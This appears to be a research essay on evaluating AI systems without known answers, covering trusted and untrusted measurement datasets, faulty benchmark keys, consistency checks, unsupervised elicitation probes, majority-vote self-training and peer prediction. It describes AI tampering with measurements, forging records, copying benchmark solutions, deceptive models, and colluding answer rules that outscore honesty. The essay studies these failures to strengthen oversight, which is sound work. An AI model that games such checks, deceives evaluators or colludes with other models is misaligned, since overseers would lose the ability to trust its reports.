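Each dataset has a *trusted* part, where the actions are simple enough that the measurements are always right, and an *untrusted* part, where the measurements are sometimes wrong. The trusted part represents the cases the overseer can verify. In practice, the overseer couldn't check a random sample of the untrusted part, because people don't understand those cases.

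Results varied widely. Four methods beat the simple approaches on the diamond programs. One of the more successful methods trained a probe to recognise what untrusted cases with conflicting measurements had in common, since something must have gone wrong in those cases. The same method did best on a set of stories about an AI asked to make a profit, including some in which it forged bank records, but it was still far from perfect.

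On these stories, probes that did well on the trusted cases did worse than chance on the rest, giving higher scores to fake successes than to real ones. A fourth set tested whether computer functions were correct, with functions of four lines or fewer as the trusted part. No method came close to what a model could do with true labels on this set, which is the one most like a problem developers face today.

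No AI tampered with anything in these experiments. The researchers wrote the vault code from templates and had GPT-4 write the stories. An AI that learned to tamper because tampering earned it rewards might do it in ways nobody thought to put in a template.

### How checked questions differ from the rest

Questions people can check easily tend to be ones they have answered many times, so an AI has probably seen more material about them. For example, textbooks have tables for standard decks but not for unusual ones.

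Training widens the difference between checkable questions and the rest, because developers can reward true answers only where they can check them. Good results on held-out checkable questions are therefore poor evidence of how the AI performs on questions where the reward depended on an evaluator's guess.

An AI may also behave differently on questions where it expects someone to check its answer. If so, the held-out cases measure only how it behaves when it expects a check.

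### Wrong answer keys

Everything so far has assumed that the known answers are correct. On difficult questions, many aren't.

FrontierMath is a benchmark of research-style mathematics problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians, and is run by the research organisation Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid and had people check them. On 12 June it released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. It had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

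Some of the errors may not have made the official answer wrong. But if a third of the official answers were wrong, an AI that solved every problem correctly would have scored 67%. An AI could have scored higher only by matching some of the wrong answers, either because it made the same mistake as the problem's author or because it had seen the answer key.

A faulty answer key, which is itself one more judgement J, distorts the measurement of information in the same way. Suppose a key to yes-or-no questions is wrong at random 10% of the time, and half the true answers are yes. An AI that is always right will appear to convey 0.531 bits per answer instead of 1, while an AI that has memorised the key, including its errors, will appear to convey the full bit.

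Programming tests have had similar trouble. SWE-bench Verified measures whether an AI can make changes to real software projects. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the benchmark was increasingly contaminated by February 2026, meaning that test material had gotten into models' training data and the cases were no longer held out. OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead.

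In July OpenAI withdrew that recommendation, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. An automated review with a final human judgement found 200 broken tasks among the 731 public ones (27.4%), while experienced software engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes four kinds of fault. Some tests demanded details that the instructions never mentioned, and some instructions left out requirements or misled the AI. These faults make a capable AI look worse. Other tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass, which makes an AI look better. The engineers chose this as the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the automated review.

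The best models' pass rate on these 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that passed 80.3% must have passed at least 75 broken ones, even if it passed every sound one. Weak tests could explain some of these passes, and copying could explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models were taking solutions from the projects' recorded histories.

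The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of the whole set, which estimated that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable. That is compatible with OpenAI's figure, since a task whose tests are too lenient is broken but can still be solved. OpenAI's engineers checked only the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged, so their count misses any faulty tasks among the other 445. Checking a random sample of those 445 would give an estimate of how many are faulty.

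## What do consistency checks show, and what can pass them?

An overseer who doesn't know the correct answers can still check whether an AI's answers are consistent with one another. Suppose the AI says a deck is safe for thirty guests and, when asked separately, says the same deck is unsafe for twenty. Without testing the deck, the overseer can tell that at least one of these answers is wrong.

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turned this idea into a general method for testing AIs that outperform people. Each check uses a relation P between questions and a relation Q between their answers. A person can verify P, and whenever P holds, the true answers must satisfy Q. In the deck example, P is that both questions concern the same deck and the second mentions fewer guests. Q is that if the deck is safe for the larger party, it is also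 safe for the smaller one. When the questions satisfy P but the AI's answers violate Q, at least one answer is false, although the check doesn't show which.

Contradictions therefore set a minimum number of errors. If the building office asks about 100 decks in this way and finds 12 contradictions, at least 12 of the 200 answers are wrong, so the AI's accuracy is at most 94%. If the office finds none, the accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%. An AI that calls every deck unsafe for any number of guests never contradicts itself, whether the decks are all dangerous or all sound.

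A check also depends on the overseer being right that P holds. Fluri and colleagues had a language model reword some of their questions and reviewed the results by hand, but they acknowledge that a few rewordings may have described a slightly different event. If so, giving different answers to the original and the reworded question would not be a contradiction.

### Chess, forecasts and bail

Chess engines play far better than any person, so people often can't tell whether an engine's verdict on a difficult position is right. But even a beginner knows that some pairs of positions must be equally good. If a player has only one legal move, for example, making it can't change who is winning. Fluri's team tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), on several such pairs:

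| Change that should not matter | Positions tested | Rating changed by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the engine's own recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

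Large contradictions were rare but serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate for Black fell to 0%, because the move allowed White to checkmate. Letting the engine search eight times as many positions reduced the failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. An algorithm designed to find contradictions found up to nine times as many as random sampling.

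Leela's ratings are still very informative about who will win. An overseer who dismissed the engine for contradicting itself would lose better chess advice than any person could give.

Language models did much worse when forecasting. The researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both now several generations old, about events years ahead. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2:

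| Check | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise or only fall do so | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The third check applies, for example, to the men's 100-metre world record, which can't get slower between 2028 and 2032. Randomness in the models' answers explained less than a fifth of the strong violations on reworded questions.

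The researchers then tried to make GPT-4 more consistent by telling it to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong violations of the first check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But strong violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on reworded questions and from 58.8% to 68.6% on Bayes' rule. These two tests used only 104 and 51 sets of questions, so the increases could be chance. Still, there was no sign that reducing one kind of contradiction reduces the others.

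The legal tests concerned decisions where the truth often can't be observed. If a court keeps a suspect in jail, nobody finds out whether the suspect would have committed a crime on bail. For each of 1,560 suspects, the researchers created ten versions that differed only in having a better or worse criminal record. In 78 cases (5%), GPT-3.5-turbo denied bail to the original suspect but granted it to a version with a worse record.

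A second legal model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. It rarely changed its verdict when researchers reworded a randomly chosen fact of the case, but half of its "no violation" verdicts flipped when they reworded the fact it weighted most heavily. Random rewording can therefore miss inconsistencies that a more targeted check would find.

### Betting against a forecaster

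*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures how bad a contradiction is by the profit someone could make from it. Suppose two candidates can't both win an election and a forecaster gives each of them a 60% chance. At those odds, it should be willing to pay $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if the first candidate wins, and another $0.60 for the same kind of ticket on the second. A trader who sells it both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, so the forecaster loses at least $0.20 whoever wins. Economists call a guaranteed profit from mismatched prices *arbitrage*.

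The published metric replaces the tickets with a market where a trader who moves the probability of the true outcome from p to p′ earns

log p′ − log p

This is the homeowner's gain from a message, with natural logarithms instead of base-2 logarithms. If exactly one of the two candidates will win, the trader does best by moving both probabilities from 60% to 50%. The trader then loses 0.182 on the winner and earns 0.223 on the loser, for a guaranteed profit of 0.041.

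On this scale, a contradiction of the same size gives the trader a larger profit when the probabilities are close to 0% or 100%. If a forecaster gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%, the total is ten points too high and the trader's profit is 0.010. If it gives them 89% and 1%, the total is ten points too low and the profit is 0.057. Paleka and colleagues counted a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. By that standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed 58% of the event-and-opposite checks on questions from forecasting websites.

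They then asked whether consistent forecasters are also accurate ones. They used 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 that they had generated from news articles, all of which had since resolved. They measured accuracy by the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better, and a forecaster that always gives 50% scores 0.25. These are the correlations between the Brier score and the arbitrage metric for four of the ten checks, and for all ten combined:

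| Check | What must hold | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| And | P(A and B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Or | P(A or B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A positive number means that forecasters who contradicted themselves more were less accurate. A second metric, based on statistical testing, did better overall, with 0.85 and 0.66.

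This evidence is useful but easy to overstate. Some models are better than others at most things, and that alone would produce a correlation. The same forecasters' error rates on ordinary exam questions had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores, not far below the combined arbitrage metric's. The sample of forecasters was also small, and the researchers don't guarantee that the pattern will hold for future ones. They also needed resolved questions to discover that the conditional check tracks accuracy while the "or" check barely does.

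The researchers built a program called ArbitrageForecaster to test whether removing contradictions from forecasts would also make them more accurate. It takes a question, generates logically related ones, asks GPT-4o-mini all of them, and finds the consistent set of probabilities a trader would use to profit from the answers. It then gives the trader's probability for the original question as its own forecast. Applying the procedure repeatedly made the forecaster more consistent on the checks it used, but did not reliably improve its performance on other checks or its Brier score.

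This makes sense because a trader who moves the numbers from 60% and 60% to 50% and 50% uses only the fact that they must add up to 100%, and adds no news about either candidate.

### A forecaster that passes every check

Let A be "the mayor wins re-election" and B be "the new bridge opens by June". A forecaster gives each 50%. It gives "A and B" 25%, "A or B" 75%, "B but not A" 25% and "B, given A" 50%.

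These numbers pass every check. The probabilities of A and its opposite add up to 100%. The probabilities of "A and B" and "A or B" also add up to 100%, the same as those of A and B. Multiplying the 50% for A by the 50% for "B, given A" produces the 25% given for "A and B". No combination of bets at these odds guarantees a trader a profit.

But the forecaster would give the mayor 50% whether the latest poll had her forty points ahead or behind, and would give the bridge 50% even if the river had washed it away. Since the forecast is the same in every state of the world, it carries zero bits of information about A or B.

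The recipe works for any set of questions. The forecaster lists every combination of events that logic allows and gives each one the same probability. A and B have four combinations, so each gets 25%. If A were instead "the mayor wins by more than ten points" and B "the mayor wins", A without B would be impossible. Three combinations would remain, and the forecaster would give A 33% and B 67%. Giving 50% to A, 50% to B and 25% to both together would now be a contradiction, so the forecaster needs some skill in logic but no knowledge of the mayor.

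Paleka and colleagues point out that a cruder forecaster, which answers 50% to everything, passes the checks for negation, rewording and one rule about expected evidence. By the conditions they list, it passes seven of the ten checks. It fails the conditional check, a three-event version of that check, and the rule that P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A). On the news questions, the arbitrage scores from these three checks tracked accuracy best. The researchers expect that passing a wide variety of checks is difficult without a consistent picture of the world. That may well be true of language models as people train them today, but a consistent picture of the world can still be false.

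For an event that does happen, here is how three forecasters compare:

| Forecaster | Probability of the event | Probability of its opposite | Guaranteed profit against it | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed, slightly inconsistent | 90% | 20% | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| Ignores all evidence | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Consistent and misinformed | 10% | 90% | 0 | 0.81 |

An overseer who ranked them by consistency would put the best one last.

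Fluri and colleagues suggest that truths are easier to keep consistent than lies. If they are right, consistency checks could still help expose an AI that lies. The checks work less well against an evaluation simulator, the AI that gives whatever answers its evaluator would accept. If the evaluator's beliefs about curved decks are consistent but wrong, the AI's answers will be too.

### Searching a model for consistent beliefs

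Researchers have also used consistency as a training signal, in the hope of finding out what a model knows without any true labels. Collin Burns and co-authors introduced the best-known method, *contrast-consistent search*, in 2022. It takes a yes-or-no question and makes two copies, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". A language model reads both, and the researchers record its internal activity each time. They subtract the average activity of all the "Yes" copies from each "Yes" copy, and do the same for the "No" copies, so that the word itself no longer gives the two away. They then train a probe that assigns a probability p⁺ to the "Yes" copy being true and p⁻ to the "No" copy, by minimising the average of

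(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The other term is small only when one of them is close to 0. A probe that gives both copies 50% scores 0.25 on this term, while one that gives them 90% and 10% scores 0.01, so this method does penalise giving both copies probabilities near 50%.

But a probe that gives the copies 10% and 90% also scores 0.01. Any probe that gets every question right has a counterpart that gets every question wrong and scores the same, so the method can at best separate true answers from false ones without showing which are which. Swapping "true" and "false" doesn't change the mutual information, but a reader needs to know which answers are true.

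A few questions with known answers can settle which reading of the probe is correct. If the probe is either right 90% of the time or wrong 90% of the time, checking it on five such questions and going with the majority picks the correct reading 99% of the time.

Known answers are less help if the probe has found something other than truth. A probe could track any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether the homeowner's surname comes before M in the alphabet. If it gives the "Yes" copy 100% and the "No" copy 0% when the surname does, and the reverse when it doesn't, the formula gives it a perfect score of zero, although surnames have nothing to do with whether decks collapse. Sebastian Farquhar and co-authors showed in 2023 that when the prompts described a character with an opinion, the method could detect agreement with the character instead of truth.

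The property the probe finds seems to depend on what stands out most in the model's internal activity. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this for several methods, including contrast-consistent search, probes trained on easy labelled questions, and prompts that used the model's own earlier answers as examples. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to tell correct solutions to school mathematics problems from incorrect ones. The researchers added a distracting feature to one randomly chosen solution in each pair. When a character in the prompt agreed with that solution, most methods' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a different tense by less than 2.

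Asking for the right property in the prompt didn't reliably help. Almost all the methods sorted a set of political statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked whether the statements were factually correct. The only exceptions were methods that combined many probes of one kind.

Canavan and colleagues also tested two complications that real overseers would face. The first is that dangerous cases are usually rare, so they trained the methods on data in which 99% or 100% of the sequences of computer commands were safe, then tested whether the methods could tell safe sequences from malicious ones. Only one method, a probe trained on easy labelled comparisons of numbers, got an AUROC above 0.75, where guessing gives 0.5. It reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. The second complication is that some questions have no factual answer.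 When the researchers mixed mathematics with statements of political values, the methods' predictions were about as confident for the values as for the mathematics.

The researchers admit that some of these datasets are artificial, and they didn't test methods that retrain the whole model. Their main worry is that such failures would go unnoticed. They could see accuracy fall because they had the answers, but someone using these methods on questions beyond human ability would see only a confident, consistent set of labels.

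*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a more demanding method, *internal coherence maximization*. It searches for labels that are logically consistent and mutually predictable according to a pretrained language model, one that has learned from text but has had no further training. Labels are mutually predictable if the model, shown some of the questions with their labels, assigns high probability to the labels on the rest. The consistency requirement is useful because labelling everything "true" would be very predictable, but would mark two different answers to the same sum as correct.

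The researchers used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without any human labels, and it performed about as well as a version trained with human supervision. The result is impressive and the task was realistic, but it was one where people could judge the outcome. The 2026 stress tests didn't include this method, but they did include a stand-in that needs less compute, prompts built from the model's own answers, which had produced labels of similar accuracy in earlier work. The stand-in, too, performed worse when there were distracting features.

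*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats internal coherence maximization, debate and related methods as versions of one procedure, which makes a model's answers to many questions jointly likely under the pretrained model. The paper calls this step unsupervised but the full training pipeline semi-supervised. Although nobody supplies the labels, they can be accurate because the pretrained model has already learned about S from a vast amount of human writing. Making the labels fit together can bring the model's messages closer to what it already knows, but by the data processing inequality, it can't add information about S that the model and the questions don't contain.

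### Rewarding the majority answer

A simpler method rewards a model for agreeing with itself. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model attempt each mathematics problem 32 times. Without using the true answers, they treated the most common answer as correct and rewarded every attempt that matched it.

At first this worked about as well as training on true answers. On two of three training sets, the model's best accuracy on new problems matched that of a model trained with the answer key. On the third and hardest set, it reached 75% of the answer-key model's final performance. Accuracy roughly doubled on all three sets.

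On the hardest set, performance then began to collapse after about 400 to 600 training steps. Accuracy on new problems started to fall, and the reward suddenly jumped. The model had begun to write essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this is an ideal policy for the reward it was given. A model that answers 7 to every problem is perfectly consistent, but its answers carry zero bits of information about any of them.

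He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out the mathematics for a single problem. Let p be the share of attempts that give the majority answer, and let β be a setting that controls how strongly training holds the model to its previous version. If training ran to completion on one round of votes, the new share would be

p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

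This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If that factor is 3 and the most common answer starts with 40% of the attempts, its share rises to 67%, then 86%, then 95%. Real training moves only part of the way each time, but as long as the majority answer stays the same, its share approaches 100%, whether or not it is right.

In their experiments, five different rewards based on a model's own confidence or agreement all produced early gains followed by decline. Some models learned to write very short answers, and others repeated themselves. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. When they trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding confidence, its answer switched between right and wrong on only three. On the other 22, its confidence in the answer it already favoured increased.

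Researchers have found four ways to postpone or avoid the collapse, two of which need some true answers. Shafayat's team could stop training near the peak by watching accuracy on the 1% of problems for which they kept the true answers. Taking all the votes from the original model, rather than from the changing one, also kept training stable. So did training on only the easiest third of the problems, even when the team chose these by how well the votes agreed. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) tested adding true answers for selected problems. An idealised selection rule, which tended to pick problems where the vote was wrong, substantially reduced collapse.

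### Scattered and shared errors

Voting adds no information to the model's answers, so the early gains also need explaining. The explanation depends on how the errors are distributed.

Suppose a model gets a problem right in 40% of its attempts, and the other 60% are spread evenly over twenty wrong answers. In a vote among 33 attempts, the right answer gets about 13 votes and each wrong answer gets about one, so the right answer almost always wins. If the wrong attempts all give the same answer instead, the right answer wins only 12% of the time. The wrong answer then typically gets 60% of the votes, compared with 40% for the right answer when the errors were scattered. An overseer who took agreement as a sign of truth would therefore be more confident in the wrong answer than in the right one.

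Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, studied how wrong labels affect a model that trains on a batch of problems at once. Each label pushes the model's parameters in some direction, and the training update is the sum of these pushes. In the models they measured, a problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the other problems in the batch accounted for the rest.

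In a simplified picture, 77 of 256 problems (30%) have wrong labels. Each of the 179 correct labels pushes the model one step north. If each wrong label pushes it one step east or west at random, those pushes mostly cancel, leaving the model about 9 steps off to one side and less than 3 degrees off course. If the wrong labels all push it east, it ends up 77 steps to the side and 23 degrees off course.

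To test this on a real model, Wilson and colleagues took true labels and flipped some of them, either at random or by a rule that marked down the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest incorrect ones. They then compared the resulting direction of training with the direction under true labels, where 1 means the same direction, 0 an unrelated one and a negative number the opposite way:

| Labels flipped | At random | By length of answer |
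|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

(Values above 1 are due to sampling error.) The value for majority votes was 0.997. The votes were often wrong on individual problems, but their errors were about as unrelated to each other as random errors.

This is how a model can correct answers it would have voted for. The model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard problems outside the training set. After 20 steps of training on votes, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between votes would produce. In a small experiment by He et al., training on problems the model got wrong also led it to correct its answers to two problems it hadn't trained on.

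Training on true answers still worked better. On 500 problems, it raised the accuracy of the majority answer from 74.7% to 84.5%, while training on votes raised it to 77.2%. Over nine steps, the errors from one step to the next tended slightly to point the same way, so they built up a little faster than random errors would. Wilson's team trained only one model, and for too few steps to reach the point where other experiments collapsed. The two sets of results are compatible, because training on votes can improve a model for the first few dozen steps, while over hundreds of steps the model can find a habit that raises agreement on every problem at once, such as always giving the same answer.

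Wilson and co-authors expect true labels to matter most where the same error recurs across many questions, as with a widely held misconception. If a model has learned from its training texts that a certain timber is stronger than it is, every vote about a deck built from it will be biased the same way. A vote among different models would help only if the others had not learned the same mistake.

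## Can other models' answers take the place of the truth?

An overseer who doesn't know whether a deck is safe can ask several AIs and compare their answers. The simplest way is to take a vote. *Peer prediction* instead scores each AI's answer by how well it helps predict another AI's answer, so an informative answer can score well even when nobody can look up the truth.

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced the method in 2005 for use with people. A website can't check whether a reviewer really disliked a hotel, but guests at the same hotel have related experiences, so one honest review is evidence about the next. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that the original method required knowing in advance how people's experiences were related. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum (2004) avoids this by asking each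 person for their own answer and a prediction of how many others will give each answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than people predicted. Prelec's guarantee requires an unlimited number of respondents, though later versions work with fewer.

### Why agreement is the wrong reward

Suppose 90% of deck designs are safe, and two AIs each judge 80% of designs correctly, with independent mistakes. One of them concludes that a design is unsafe. Because unsafe designs are rare, there is a 62% chance that the other AI will call it safe. If the overseer rewards agreement, the first AI is more likely to be rewarded if it answers "safe" despite its conclusion.

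Peer prediction removes this incentive. Call the AI being scored the source and the other AI the target, and write Aₛ and Aₜ for their answers. A third party, called the expert, predicts the target's answer with and without seeing the source's. The source's score is

log₂ Pr(Aₜ | Aₛ) − log₂ Pr(Aₜ)

This is the homeowner's gain from a message, with the target's answer in place of the true state. In the example, the expert initially gives the target a 26% chance of answering "unsafe". If the source answers "unsafe", this rises to 38%. The source then scores 0.565 bits if the target also answers "unsafe" and loses 0.266 if it answers "safe". Given what the source knows, it gains 0.054 bits on average by answering "unsafe" and loses 0.051 by answering "safe". The honest answer, "unsafe", therefore has the higher expected score even though the target will probably disagree.

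To find the average score over all questions, multiply the score for each pair of answers by how often that pair occurs, and add up:

Σ P(aₛ, aₜ) log₂ [P(aₜ | aₛ) / P(aₜ)] = H(Aₜ) − H(Aₜ | Aₛ) = I(Aₛ; Aₜ)

If the expert's probabilities are right, the average score is the mutual information between the two answers. Kong and Schoenebeck showed in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) that the methods of Miller and Prelec both fit this pattern. This score favours honesty because, by the data processing inequality, an AI cannot increase the mutual information by scrambling its answer before reporting it.

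The measure of how informative an AI's messages are stays the same if the AI swaps "safe" and "unsafe". Kong and Schoenebeck proved that no truthful method can reward honest answers strictly more than relabelled ones unless its designer knows the statistics of the answers in advance.

### From the other model's answer to the world

The overseer wanted to know I(S;Aₛ), the information in the source's answer about the deck, and has measured I(Aₛ;Aₜ). To get from one to the other, the overseer needs an assumption called *conditional independence*. It means that among designs with the same true state, the source's answer gives no clue to the target's. The only link between the answers is then the state itself:

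Aₛ ← S → Aₜ

By the data processing inequality, I(Aₛ;Aₜ) ≤ I(S;Aₛ), so the average score can underestimate informativeness but never overestimate it.

Without conditional independence, this limit fails. Suppose two AIs have both learned from the same web forum that dark-stained decks are dangerous. Half of all designs specify a dark stain, which has nothing to do with whether a deck holds thirty guests. Both AIs call every dark deck unsafe and every pale one safe. Each one's answer predicts the other's perfectly, so both earn the maximum score. Here is how this compares with other pairs, when half the designs are safe:

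| The AI being scored and its peer | Average score, bits | Information about safety in the scored AI's answer, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Each right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes | 0.096 | 0.278 |
| Each right 80% of the time, always with the same mistakes | 1 | 0.278 |
| Both go by the colour of the stain | 1 | 0 |
| Always right, with a peer that goes by the stain | 0 | 1 |

The overseer can't test conditional independence from the answers alone. To see whether one AI's mistakes predict the other's, the overseer would first have to sort the designs into safe and unsafe ones.

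Prelec's method relies on a different kind of independence. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the method as a training reward for language models, assumes that respondents' private opinions are independent once the overall distribution of answers is fixed. But if 70% of respondents believe the story about dark stain, that belief is part of the distribution. Honest respondents who believe the story will report it, and the method cannot mark it as false.

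### A small expert for large models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. Several participant models answer the same question, typically in 300 to 1,000 words. A language model called the expert reads three other questions with answers from two students called Alice and Bob. It then reads the new question and Alice's answer, and the researchers calculate the probability that it would write Bob's answer word for word. They repeat this with all of Alice's answers removed. The difference between the two log-probabilities is Alice's score.

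Each participant takes a turn as Alice and as Bob. If there are several experts, the scores are added up. The expert never has to decide who is right. The full method also scores the expert for accurate predictions, but the experiments didn't use this part.

The researchers collected 37,079 questions from existing benchmarks, covering 85 domains including mathematics, medicine and law. They turned the multiple-choice questions into open ones and used the answer keys only to check how well the method had worked.

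For the training experiment, the researchers first made Llama 3.1 8B deceptive by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to reverse this using peer prediction scores. The participants were four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one of them instructed to deceive, and the expert was SmolLM-135M, about a sixtieth of their size. The researchers trained the deceptive model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair, which recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on grades that a model gave the answers directly worked less well, even when the grader had 7 billion parameters.

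This is an impressive result for such a small expert, but only one of the four participants had been told to deceive, so the expert was predicting mostly honest answers.

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could distinguish honest from deceptive answers when both came from the same model under different instructions. AI judges that graded answers from 1 to 10 did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100 times, and it usually worked better as the gap grew.

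Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A juror who can work out the case alone barely needs an informant, but one who can't must rely on the informant's testimony. When the expert has to rely on an answer in the same way, an honest answer helps a lot and a deceptive one does a lot of damage.

This explanation requires an expert that is easily misled. Mutual information is symmetric, so I(Aₛ;Aₜ) = I(Aₜ;Aₛ). With only two participants, an expert that assigned the correct probabilities to their answers would give both the same average score, even if one always told the truth and the other always lied. If a real expert scores the honest participant higher, the difference must come from errors in the expert's predictions, such as treating the liar's answers as true. Small models may make this error fairly reliably, but it isn't part of the theorem.

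The method also worked on a model that had become misleading through training on human feedback. But this model was one of Wen and colleagues' reading models. These were given only shortened passages in training, so the model may not have had the answers it was supposedly hiding.

### Where the scores fail

The average peer prediction score in a domain often tracked accuracy, but not in every subject:

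| Subject | Correlation between score and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| All science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 0.66 |
| All other subjects | 0.33 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

In general knowledge, higher scores went with lower accuracy. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the method works better in science because models' background beliefs differ less there. Common misconceptions could also explain part of the pattern, since an answer that repeats a popular error is a good predictor of what other models will write.

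The choice of expert mattered at least as much. The researchers measured how well scores predicted whether individual answers were correct, with participants of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

| Size of expert or judge, parameters | Peer prediction | Direct grading |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
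| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the 7-billion-parameter expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low even when the scores are good, but this can't explain a negative correlation. The best result in the table comes from having a 7-billion-parameter model grade the answers directly.

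An expert's size alone doesn't determine whether it scores honest answers above deceptive ones. When Qwen2.5-7B gave both kinds of answer to the same questions, a 360-million-parameter expert scored the honest answer higher 79% of the time. A 3-billion-parameter expert did so only 44% of the time, which is worse than chance. Both experts were smaller than Qwen2.5-7B.

An overseer with several candidate experts could therefore get opposite rankings of the same models. Qiu and colleagues suggest trying the candidates on a small set of tasks with known answers and keeping the one that does best. This is sensible, but it requires knowing the truth for those tasks. It also assumes that an expert that works on them will work where the answers are unknown, and the table of subjects gives some reason to doubt that.

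The mix of participants can also reverse the result. With four participants and Mistral 7B as the expert, a single deceptive participant scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive participants scored higher. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest participants still scored higher when two were deceptive, but results varied when three were. Even then, a participant that switched from honesty to deception while the others stayed the same generally lowered its own score.

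### What the equilibrium guarantee covers

The theory is about that last comparison, in which only one participant changes. Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answering is a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, meaning that if everyone else is honest, no participant can raise its expected score by changing its own behaviour. They also prove that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. Scrambling either the source's answer or the target's can't increase the mutual information between them.

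The proof assumes that participants and experts start with the same probabilities for everyone's answers. A second theorem doesn't need this assumption if there are enough participants and experts and their beliefs are drawn from the same population. "Honest" here means only that a model reports its own answer, so two models that sincerely believe the story about dark stain count as honest.

The guarantee doesn't rule out collusion. Suppose all the AIs answer "safe" when the homeowner's surname has an even number of letters and "unsafe" when it has an odd number. If only one AI goes back to assessing decks, its answers no longer predict the others', and its score falls to zero. The surname rule is therefore an equilibrium too. If half of surnames have an even number of letters, AIs following the rule score 1 bit per answer, while honest AIs that are right 80% of the time with independent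 mistakes score only 0.096 bits.

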